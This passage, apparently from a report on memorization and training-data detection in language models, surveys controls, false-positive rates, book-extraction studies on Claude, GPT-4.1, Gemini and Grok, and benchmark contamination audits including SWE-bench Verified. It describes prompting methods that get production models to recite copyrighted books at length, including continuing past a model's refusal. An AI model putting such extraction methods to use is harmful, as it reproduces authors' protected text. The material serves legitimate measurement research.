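With 10-token suffixes and greedy decoding, the model completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the unseen passages, which is the false-positive rate. A study that tested only training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. The model would probably have produced about a quarter of those completions without training on the passages, but the comparison can't identify which ones. All the passages in that group were in the training data, so the claim that the model trained on them is true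 even where memorization didn't cause the completion.

With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% comes from a single completed control, because the formula adds one to the count and gives 2/5,001. That control turned out to contain older text, so the model completed no passage that was new to it.

The researchers then repeated the greedy test for every suffix length from 1 to 50 tokens. The table gives the measured rates without the extra one in the formula, but the three-token figures are approximate.

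| Suffix length | Training passages completed | Unseen passages completed | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% | 7 | 1.1 |
| 3 tokens | about 32% | about 22% | about 10 | about 1.5 |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.8% | 5.7 | about 4 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% | 0.72 | 37 |

The percentage-point gap between the two completion rates peaks at about three tokens, then shrinks because the model completes fewer passages of either kind. The ratio of the rates keeps growing, and it determines how much a completion changes the odds that a passage was in the training data. An editor who starts with a 1% probability that a Wikipedia passage was in the training data would raise it to about 4% after a 10-token completion and about 27% after a 50-token one.

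The second figure is well short of the editor's near certainty about the flood article, because 5,000 controls can't show that a false-positive rate is below about one in 5,000. The editor's stronger conclusion depends on how surprising the article's own wording is, which a count of completed controls doesn't measure.

With the generation probability, unlike with greedy decoding, a tester can choose a false-positive rate first and then find the matching threshold. Cooper and colleagues calculated this probability for sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, a common setting. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, they had to require a probability of 95% for a 10-token suffix, because some endings are almost certain even when the model has not seen the text. For a 50-token suffix, a threshold of about 9 in a million was enough.

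After the false-positive rate is subtracted, 1.06% of the training passages count as memorized at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50. The longer test therefore detects more memorization, although the model completes far fewer passages at that length. The same ordering held for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2.

### Whole books

An author usually wants to know about an entire book. Overlapping windows from one book share most of their text, so they aren't separate draws from a population and the ranking argument fails. Cooper and colleagues instead compare each of four books from Books3, a collection that Meta used to train Llama 3.1, with a book that the same author published after the model's training ended. In two of the pairs, both books belong to the same series.

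They used the sliding windows from their earlier study of books to calculate the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would generate each 50-token suffix. After removing quotations from the newer book, they took its highest suffix probability, rounded it up to the next power of ten and used the result as the threshold for the older book. Coverage is the share of the older book's characters that fall within at least one suffix above the threshold.

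| Author | Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage with the threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown | *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Suzanne Collins | *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates | *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
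| Joseph Finder | *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | almost none | not reported |

In *Killer Instinct*, one window cleared the threshold. If the model has seen neither of two books of similar length, the most predictable passage is about equally likely to be in either, so a single window just above the threshold is weak evidence. Coverage of 31% or more is stronger evidence, especially as it falls only slightly when the threshold rises 100,000-fold. *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but its scores resemble those of a book the model never saw.

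These thresholds are so low that most of the memorized text would never appear in an ordinary completion test. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts to produce with 95% confidence, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could produce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if up to five edits in 50 tokens are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for passages that exceed the threshold and would also appear within a realistic number of attempts. Only testers who can read the model's token probabilities can obtain the rest of the evidence.

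The near-verbatim figure relies on a method from Cooper and colleagues' paper on near-verbatim extraction. The method keeps the most probable partial continuations at each step, usually 20, and adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower limit because the search misses some close variants, but the search takes only about as much compute as generating 20 random samples. Accepting near misses also raises the scores of unseen text, so near-verbatim tests need their own threshold, which for *The Hunger Games* was 10^−26 instead of 10^−27.

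Some works have no good match among new texts. For Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, a tester would have to use new mysteries by other writers, or new English prose in general, and report that choice. A cautious option is to apply the highest of the four thresholds, 10^−21, to every book.

### Old text among the controls

Duplicates also make the controls unreliable, because new writing quotes old writing. The control book, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, came out in 2025 but repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which many web pages reproduce, and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. If the researchers had left these passages in, one famous line could have pushed the threshold close to 1, and hardly any of *The Hunger Games* would have cleared it. They used the AI model Claude to search the web for the sources of the highest-scoring windows, and removed a passage only after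 a person confirmed that it was older text.

The Wikipedia controls had the same problem on a small scale. Twelve of the 5,000 passages from 2024 contained text from before the training cutoff, and ten of those were among the highest-scoring controls. At the strictest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls allow, 0.02%, the threshold is the highest control score. With the twelve passages included, only 0.44% of the training passages counted as memorized beyond the false-positive rate. Removing the twelve raised the figure to 3.06%, about seven times as high.

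Old text among the controls raises the threshold, so the tester misses memorized passages but makes no extra false claims. Badly matched controls can lower it. If the Gazette's newer articles are harder to predict because they mention newer events, as Zhang and colleagues warned, their scores are too low. The threshold is then too low as well, and more unseen articles pass than the stated false-positive rate allows.

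Cleaning the controls by discarding only high-scoring ones can lower the threshold but never raise it. If some of the discarded passages were really new, the false-positive rate is higher than reported. Testers should therefore report which controls they removed and why. Cleaning is impossible for suffixes of one or two tokens, because nearly every such continuation occurs somewhere in older text.

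Boilerplate complicates this comparison. In their earlier study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel from 2025, and found no extractable text except the copyright notice. A strict cleaning would remove the notice from the controls, since publishers have long used similar wording. But if the passage under test is also a copyright notice, removing notices from the controls makes it look as if the model memorized the passage from one particular book. The tester has to keep standard wording in both the test passages and the controls, or remove it from both.

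### Prompts that supply the answer

A prompt can lead a model to produce text that was not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and told it to repeat them word for word. It succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer entries. A tester who tried only the first group could have reported a 70% extraction rate. Earlier researchers forbade such prompts. A matched comparison makes this rule unnecessary, because the newer entries score as high as the training entries and so raise the threshold for evidence of training use.

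The search that made Llama 2 13B produce Jalen Brunson's sentence from 2026 adapts a method that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their method counts a string as memorized if some prompt with fewer tokens than the string makes the model output it. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which has 17 tokens, the search found a 14-token prompt. The prompt for Brunson's sentence was one token shorter than the sentence, so under this rule Llama 2 had memorized it, even though Brunson said it after the model's training ended.

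Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the success condition to get either result, because 11 of 16 prompts that the original software marked as successful did not reproduce their target. Their result shows that passing the test isn't enough to establish that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, though it may have. Schwarzschild and colleagues had run controls with random strings and recent news articles, and none passed. But they ran those controls on the Pythia models, while their main results concerned famous quotations on other models.

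A summary in the prompt can also reveal some of the text being tested. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of copyrighted books, fine-tuned commercial and open models to turn plot summaries into prose in an author's style, then prompted them with summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning. It sampled 100 outputs per passage, counted every run of five or more words that matched anywhere in the book, and reported that some models reproduced 85% to 90% of a book.

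Cooper objects that five words are too few and that the summaries supply much of the wording. In an invented example, a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight consecutive words in the book. The study discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this sentence shares no five-word run with the prompt, so the match would count as memorization.

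As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on invented stories instead of real books. They described extraction under this control as near zero, but GPT-4o still reached 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Changing the fine-tuning data doesn't change whether the tested book was in the original training data. The study lacks a control that puts books published after the models' training through the same steps and reports their coverage. Cooper doesn't dispute the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, because neither luck nor a summary could account for them.

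### When different kinds of text pass for members

Even unseen controls can mislead if they are the wrong kind of text, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured by how much. It sorted documents into 7,814 pairs that were alike in source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. It then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the inserted documents and compared the resulting model with the released one, which had trained on the same data in the same order except where the insertions replaced it.

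The experiment measured changes in probability, not completions. The predictability of scientific papers inserted into the training data rose by an average of 0.033 bits per token more than that of papers left out. But the papers left out also became more predictable, by 0.061 bits per token, probably because most of the inserted text was other scientific papers. At these rates, training on similar papers would make a 50-token passage about 8 times as probable, and training on the paper itself would multiply that by about 3.

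A tester who compared these papers with ordinary web posts would mistake the difference between the two kinds of text for evidence of training. When the researchers compared 13 papers that neither model had been trained on with question-and-answer posts from StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers doesn't help, because the difference is systematic. With controls of the same kind as the papers, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect papers that had been in the training data 80% of the time.

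File formats can have the same effect. In one group of pairs, the researchers inserted text from one paper's LaTeX source, the code used to typeset it, and scored the partner paper using text from its PDF. The released model had seen neither paper, yet its scores separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers scored both sets in the same format, the AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF, close to guessing. An editor who compares articles copied from the Gazette's website with controls scanned from the printed paper would have this problem.

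For single documents, the evidence remained weak even with good controls. At a 1% false-positive rate, the researchers detected 3.8% of the documents they had inserted once. If only 0.2% of the documents under test had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false positives. Among scientific papers, detection rose from 6% for one copy to 79% for eight, consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that repetition makes membership easier to detect. A 50-token verbatim completion is much rarer than a small rise in probability and is much stronger evidence, but choosing comparable controls is a problem for both.

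On many published collections for testing membership, a test can score well without detecting membership. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reviews collections that sort texts by date. One treats StackExchange posts from before January 2017 as members of the training data and posts from after May 2023 as non-members, so a test that only recognises older posts would score well on it.

Researchers who have an open model and its training order can use a cleaner method. *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a version of the model saved partway through training and treats the data already processed as members and the data still to come as non-members. The developer shuffled the data before training, so the two groups have the same mix of sources and dates. The benchmark also runs "blind" classifiers, which try to tell the groups apart without using the model. If one succeeds, the groups differ in some way other than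 membership. The editor could run the same check on the Gazette's old and new articles.

Another approach is to compare texts on the same subject. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a text was in the training data using only the model's output, by sampling several continuations of the text and measuring how much of the real ending they share. One set of tests paired the 2016 version of a Wikipedia summary with the version from 2024 or later, keeping only pairs that differed substantially in wording and by no more than 20% in length. This removes most differences of topic. However, the newer version may keep sentences from the older one, which would make it a contaminated control, and other sites have had eight more years to copy the older version. A model may therefore complete the older version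 because it occurs more often on the web, even if the developer never collected it from Wikipedia.

### Why no control identifies the copy

The editor cannot use these controls to find out which copy of the flood article the developer used. Every control is a text with no copy in the training data, so the comparison tests only whether some copy of the article was there. The value of p would be just as low if the model had learned the article from one of the forty reprints rather than from the Gazette's page.

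In their earlier study of books, Cooper and colleagues used a different kind of control. They kept the copyrighted books but tested Phi 4, a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 still completed some passages. These were famous quotations that appear on many web pages, and the researchers conclude that Phi 4 probably memorized them from there. Inferring from these completions that the model had trained on the passages would very likely be correct, but inferring that its developers had trained it on the books would be wrong.

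To test the claim about the source, the editor would need articles whose reprints were in the training data while the Gazette's own page was not. Suppose the Gazette had always sent its articles to partner papers but had flipped a coin to decide which ones to also post on its own site. The editor could then compare how often a model completes articles from each group. If one more copy raises the completion rate only from 60% to 60.1%, as in the earlier example with 199 other copies, the editor would need nearly four million articles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

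## Tests on released models whose training data are secret

The comparisons with unseen text were easiest to interpret for OLMo 2, because anyone can search its training data. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI don't publish the data behind their commercial models, so a tester who gets one of these models to recite a passage can't check that the passage was in the data and has to infer it from the recitation. The recitation must be too long and too close to the original for predictability to explain it, and the same procedure should fail on text the model can't have seen. The companies also rarely reveal full token probabilities, so testers usually can't use thresholds like those Cooper and colleagues derived from pairs of books by the same author.

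In 2023, Nasr and colleagues could not see ChatGPT's training data, so they assembled a large collection of text that its developer had probably used. They counted an output as extracted only if it shared a run of at least 50 consecutive tokens with that collection. Later researchers have mostly started from a known work, such as a novel, and measured how much of it a model can reproduce.

### Reciting a book from its opening lines

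Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first part of a book's opening lines and asked it to continue the text word for word. If a single unbroken match covered at least 60% of the remaining opening words, they kept asking the model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book. They chose 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the results don't describe a typical book.

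A model that recites tens of thousands of words will sometimes skip a line or change a spelling, and an exact comparison would then fail. The researchers therefore measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks:

1. Convert the book and the output to lower case, make quotation marks and dashes uniform, and split both texts into words.
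2. Find the longest run of words that the two texts share, then repeat the search in the text before it and after it. This gives a list of matching blocks in the order of the book.
3. Join neighbouring blocks if no more than two words separate them, then discard blocks with fewer than 20 matching words.
4. Join the remaining blocks if no more than ten words separate them, then discard blocks with fewer than 100 matching words.
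5. Add up the matching words that are left and divide by the length of the book.

The gaps must also be about equally long in both texts, which keeps the program from joining unrelated passages. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, small differences from the book split Claude's output into six blocks. The program joined them into one block of 141 matching words and did not count the nine words of the book that fell into the gaps.

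Ahmed and colleagues required 100 words because they couldn't check the training data, so claiming to have extracted a passage also meant claiming that it had been in the data. A hundred words are about 130 to 140 tokens, compared with 50 in a standard test. Cooper and colleagues found that the most predictable passages in recent books carried about 1.4 bits of surprise per token. At that rate, 130 tokens carry 182 bits, and a model that had never seen the passage would produce it in fewer than one in 10^54 random samples. The permitted gaps make an accidental match easier, but the results did not change substantively when Ahmed and colleagues tried a stricter version that limited the edits within short gaps.

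The measure misses some real recitation, such as passages the model produces out of order. It also misses recitation of short texts. If a model continued the Harbour Gazette's 50-token flood passage perfectly, the recall would be zero, because the passage is shorter than 100 words.

The table shows recall for eight of the books, calculated from the published word counts. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the paper's main text gives slightly higher figures of 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini and 70.3% for Grok.

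| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | not reported |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
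| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |

A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but by then it had reproduced about 3,200 words, including one block of 821. Gemini's longest block from the same book was 9,070 words.

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose different settings for each one and mostly report a single run per book. For Gemini, they tried nine combinations of two settings on *Harry Potter* and used the one with the highest recall, so 74% is a best result, not a typical one. Choosing the best of nine attempts hardly weakens the evidence of training, because an event with a probability below one in 10^54 would still almost certainly not happen in nine attempts.

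As a control, the researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, at least six months after the stated end of each model's training data. None of the models got past the opening lines. One control is too few to estimate an error rate, and with only one, the conformal test can't give a p-value below 1/2. The models also failed at the opening of *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012, so failure at this stage isn't limited to unseen books. Nearly all the evidence here comes from the length of the matches, which is sufficient for blocks of several thousand words.

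Ahmed and colleagues conclude only that the passages they recovered were in the training data. For the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely, they extend this conclusion to the whole book.

### How much recall varies between books and models

Researchers can study open-weight models in more detail because anyone can download their parameters. Cooper and colleagues ran the sliding-window test on 200 books and 14 models. They drew half of the books at random from Books3 and chose the other half to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. Meta had trained its Llama models on Books3, but the developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma had not disclosed whether they used it.

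Most models had memorized almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B assigned a generation probability of at least 0.1% to about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but passages above that threshold covered about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book. Passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of it. *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, was also in Books3, but less than 0.4% of it was extractable from any of the models. Memorization therefore varies too much between books for an average to be good evidence about a particular author's book, or for *Harry Potter* to be good evidence about books in general.

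Coverage also differed between models of about the same size. With 50-token prefixes, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. A longer prefix can increase coverage. For *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix.

The researchers also had Llama 3.1 70B write out *Harry Potter* as one continuous text. They started with the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and outputs the most probable one it finds. The generated text gradually replaced the oldest part of the prompt. After the opening tokens, the researchers supplied only chapter headings, which they inserted when the model would otherwise have stopped. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on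 a scale where 1 is identical.

The researchers conclude that the developers of the models with undisclosed data very likely trained on at least parts of some of these books. When a model completes only a few passages of a book, those passages may be quotations it learned from elsewhere. The seven largest models all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both famous quotations with many copies online. Phi 4 completed famous quotations in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including verses from the King James Bible and a passage from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

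### Matches of five words

Other studies draw conclusions from much shorter matches. Chang and colleagues, in *Speak, Memory* (2023), removed a character's name from short passages of fiction and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill it in. A correct name suggests that the model knows something about the book, but doesn't show that it can recite the book. The models did better on books whose passages occur more often on the web. Karamolegkou and colleagues, in *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023), measured how much of language models' output overlapped with popular books. Cooper and colleagues criticise this study for having no controls on unseen text. Without them, a reader can't tell how much of the overlap is due to the text being predictable.

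Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) counted short matches on a larger scale in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who retrained models without exact copies.) They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries, then tested them on 81 books. On average, matching runs of five or more words covered 35% of a book when the fine-tuning data came from the same author, and 49% when the models were fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on books by other authors.

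Five words are only about seven tokens, and this method gives a model many chances to match them. Generating 100 outputs for each passage of a 100,000-word book produces about 10 million words, any of which can match any part of the book. For comparison, OLMo 2 32B completed 1.8% of unseen 10-token suffixes with only one attempt at each.

A passage from Ahmed and colleagues' tests shows how easily a five-word match can occur. *A Game of Thrones* has the sentence "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", and GPT-4.1's version of the scene has "A shadow emerged from the trees". The first five words are the same, so a five-word rule would count a match, while the 100-word rule counted nothing. GPT-4.1 may have learned the scene from the book, but five common words can't establish that.

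Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much coverage arises by chance. Average coverage was 0.9% between two unrelated books and 11.1% between a book and the models' output for an unrelated book. The second figure is well below 35% and 49%, but it is probably too low a baseline, because output about one novel doesn't contain the names and events of another. The 19.4% that GPT-4o reached on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on invented stories is a closer comparison, though memorization may account for part of that figure.

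Most of the coverage came from the shortest runs:

| Length of matching run | Share of coverage, same author | Share of coverage, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10 to 19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Counting only runs of at least 50 words would reduce the average coverage for other authors from 49% to about 3%, but a few books would still have high coverage. For example, such runs in GPT-4o cover 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which is strong evidence that most of the novel's text was in the training data.

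The summaries in the prompts can also supply part of the answer. They were about half as long as the passages, kept the characters' names and followed the order of events. On average, they contained 57% of a passage's proper nouns and about 20% of its other main words. The researchers discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the summary, but a sentence built from a summary can pass that filter, as Cooper's example of Frodo and Sam showed.

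Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested whether summaries that shared more wording with a passage led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlation was close to zero on all four measures of overlap. This is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the long matches. It doesn't address Cooper's objection to the short ones, because the test used only the longest match for each passage.

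The best evidence of memorization in these tests is output that matches the wrong part of the book. Among matches of more than 20 words, 40% of GPT-4o's, 21% of Gemini's and 14% of DeepSeek's came from a different passage than the one summarized. A summary is unlikely to supply the wording of a passage it doesn't describe, so these matches probably came from the training data.

### Quotations, sample chapters and complete copies

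If a model recites text from a famous book, the text may have come from a quotation, an excerpt, a pirated copy or a legal edition. A recited first chapter is especially weak evidence that the developer had the whole book, since publishers often release opening chapters as free samples and print them in other books. The Books3 file of the first *Harry Potter* novel ends with the first chapter of the second, so a model could learn that chapter without its developer collecting the second novel. Tests that start from a book's opening lines are therefore likely to cover its most copied part.

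Scattered quotations are an implausible source for a recitation that is long, includes passages nobody would quote, and continues from one scene to the next. Suppose each 100-word stretch of a novel has a 90% chance of being quoted somewhere, which is generous for all but the most famous books. If the stretches were independent, quotations would cover a given run of 6,000 words only 0.2% of the time, and an entire 80,000-word book about 3 times in 10^37. The model would also have to learn how the pieces join, and in the fine-tuning experiments, models usually failed to complete a text after training on overlapping 25-token pieces of it.

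By this reasoning, Claude's recitation of *1984* and Llama's recitation of *Harry Potter* almost certainly show that each model's training data included a complete or nearly complete copy of the book it recited. GPT-4.1's 3,200 words from *Harry Potter* show only that its training data included a copy of the opening chapter. Gemini's longest block, at 9,070 words, is too long for an ordinary quotation, but it could come from an excerpt of one or two chapters. The other long blocks from the same run make a fuller copy more likely.

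Even if a model recites a whole book, that doesn't show which copy it was trained on. *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* are out of copyright in the United States, and many sites carry them in full. *1984* is still in copyright there but not in Britain, so complete copies can be legally available online. According to Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude, so a recited novel need not have come from a pirated file.

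To narrow down the source, the same researchers searched two web collections, with more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for the 50 longest matches from each book. About 90% of the matches longer than 150 words had no exact copy in either collection. They also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection, and they call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models learned from complete pirated copies.

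Two of their results weaken this argument. When they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, the share of long matches missing from the web collections fell from about 90% to about 13%. Most of these passages were therefore on the web in nearly identical form, and a model can learn a text from near-duplicates. The remaining 13% are better evidence of another source, but the two collections don't contain the whole web. The models also tended to reproduce more of the books that had more ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers (a correlation of 0.70), which the researchers take as a sign that web copies contributed.

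The presence of 80 of the 81 books in pirated collections doesn't distinguish between sources either, because most are bestsellers or books by prize-winning authors, which large pirate libraries would be expected to hold whether or not a developer used those libraries. In the 200-book study, all the books were in Books3, and Meta trained Llama on Books3, but Llama 3.1 70B memorized some of them almost completely and others hardly at all, so presence in Books3 can't explain the difference. Most likely, popular books had many other copies in the training data, so any single file probably mattered least for the books that a model reproduces best.

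### Chatbots that copy a live page

A chatbot may also reproduce a text that its developer never used for training. Many chatbots can search the web and add the text of a page to the prompt, and the model can then copy from it. OLMo 2 copied unseen Wikipedia passages from its prompt as often as passages from its training data, so this kind of copying is not evidence of memorization.

Suppose the editor of the Gazette pastes the first half of the flood article into a chatbot, which searches the web for the words, finds a copy of the article and returns the second half. The match is perfect, but the model may have neither trained on the article nor memorized it. The text may not have come from the Gazette's copy either, because the chatbot may have fetched a reprint. Even if a publisher has blocked a company's training crawler, the chatbot may still find the article through search, because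 some companies use a separate search crawler that the publisher may not have blocked.

The simplest precaution is to turn web search off and record the settings. A tester can run an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection. Ahmed and colleagues queried the commercial models through developer interfaces, where web search is usually a separate option. In an informal trial, they recovered the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from the ChatGPT web application, more than they could reliably get through the developer interface. They suggest that their main figures may therefore understate what ordinary users could obtain. However, the novel's full text is online, so a tester would have to rule out web search before treating such a result as evidence of memorization.

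If the editor can't tell whether search is on, they can check with new articles. If the chatbot completes a story the Gazette posted that morning, the text must come from somewhere other than its training data. The new articles have to be as easy to find online as the text under test. The chatbot would fail to complete an unpublished draft whether or not search was on, and the editor might then wrongly conclude that it had recited the flood article from memory.

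## Benchmark questions and planted marker strings

Benchmark makers, like the editor of the Harbour Gazette, want to know whether a developer's secret training collection included what they published, in their case a set of questions. The source of the copy matters less to them than to the editor, because a question copied from a forum can inflate a model's score as easily as one from the benchmark's own files.

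### Giving a model half a question

Outsiders can't search a model's training data with overlap rules as its developers can, so Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, used completion. They drew ten random items from the training or test portion of a dataset and gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the first part of each. One prompt named the dataset and the portion and asked for the rest exactly as it appeared there. A second prompt asked only for a continuation. If the first prompt produced one exact match in ten, or two near matches, they counted the whole portion as contaminated.

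By this rule, GPT-4 had seen test or validation items from three of seven datasets: AG News (news snippets), XSum (one-sentence summaries of articles) and WNLI (pronoun puzzles). For the AG News test items, naming the dataset raised the average overlap between GPT-4's completions and the real endings from 0.16 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The name should make little difference if GPT-4 had learned a snippet only from the newspaper that first published it, so a large improvement suggests that the training data held a copy labelled with the dataset's name.

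But a dataset's name can also reveal the form of the answer. In one WNLI item, a dog chases a cat up a tree and "It waited at the top." Given the dataset's name, GPT-4 produced the exact second sentence, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence with the same meaning. Each second sentence in WNLI replaces a pronoun with a noun, so a model that had only read a description of the dataset could have produced the exact match.

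GPT-4's judgments of the matches agreed with those of human graders in 27 of 28 cases. Because the graders applied the same rule to the same outputs, this agreement measures how well GPT-4 recognises a match but doesn't measure how often a match means contamination. In a better check, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had failed to complete, and it then reproduced at least one item from each exactly. This shows that the test can detect contamination, but it doesn't give the test's false-positive rate.

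In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut mathematics questions short, had two models of similar size complete them using greedy decoding, and counted exact matches. The questions came from MATH-500, an older benchmark that many websites carry, and from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after both models were released.

| Share of question given | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench |
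|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65.8% | 17.8% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 54.6% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

With 20% of the question missing, both models completed 5 of the 100 new questions, so some endings are easy to guess. With 40% missing, they completed none. The new questions may differ in style from the old ones, but predictable endings in MATH-500 would have helped Llama too. Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500.

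Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen still answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly. Some researchers had reported that Qwen improved at MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards brought no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, and they concluded that the earlier gains came from recalling the benchmark.

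For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of exam questions with images, researchers gave three frontier models the first 35% of each question, with and without the exam's name and year. They left out questions of 150 tokens or fewer because many open with generic instructions. The models usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation, and the researchers found no strong evidence of memorization. Failed completions like these are weak evidence that the questions were absent from the training data.

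### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known case of 2026 involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's solution. The reference solution, or gold patch, is the fix that the project's own programmers wrote.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task description, the gold patch and the tests, and adapted its prompts to what the other model revealed. One judge model graded the replies, another checked the strongest cases to make sure that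 GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks.

OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected. The 59.4% in its post is the share of 138 audited tasks that had flawed tests or descriptions, a separate problem. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gives a count, based on showing models only a task's ID and a few facts from its description. Every model evaluated showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks (over 325) and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18% (over 90). The larger figure presumably includes tasks for which a model only named the right file or function, which it could know from the project's public code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled file paths up to 76%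 of the time, but also up to 53% of the time for external files.

OpenAI's three published examples differ in strength as evidence:

- **GPT-5.2** received a task's ID and the hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It wrote the exact two-line fix, which returns early if the username or password is missing. The hint suggests most of this, and only the password condition is surprising.
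- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a code comment word for word, along with the four lines of code beneath it. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the project's public code before anyone wrote the fix. The recital shows that Opus had learned the project's code, but not that it had seen the repair or the benchmark.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only an ID and supplied the bug, the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers. Nothing in the prompt could have supplied these, so they must have come from training. But the ID contains the number of the original code change on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, so the project's history could have taught Gemini the fix without the benchmark.

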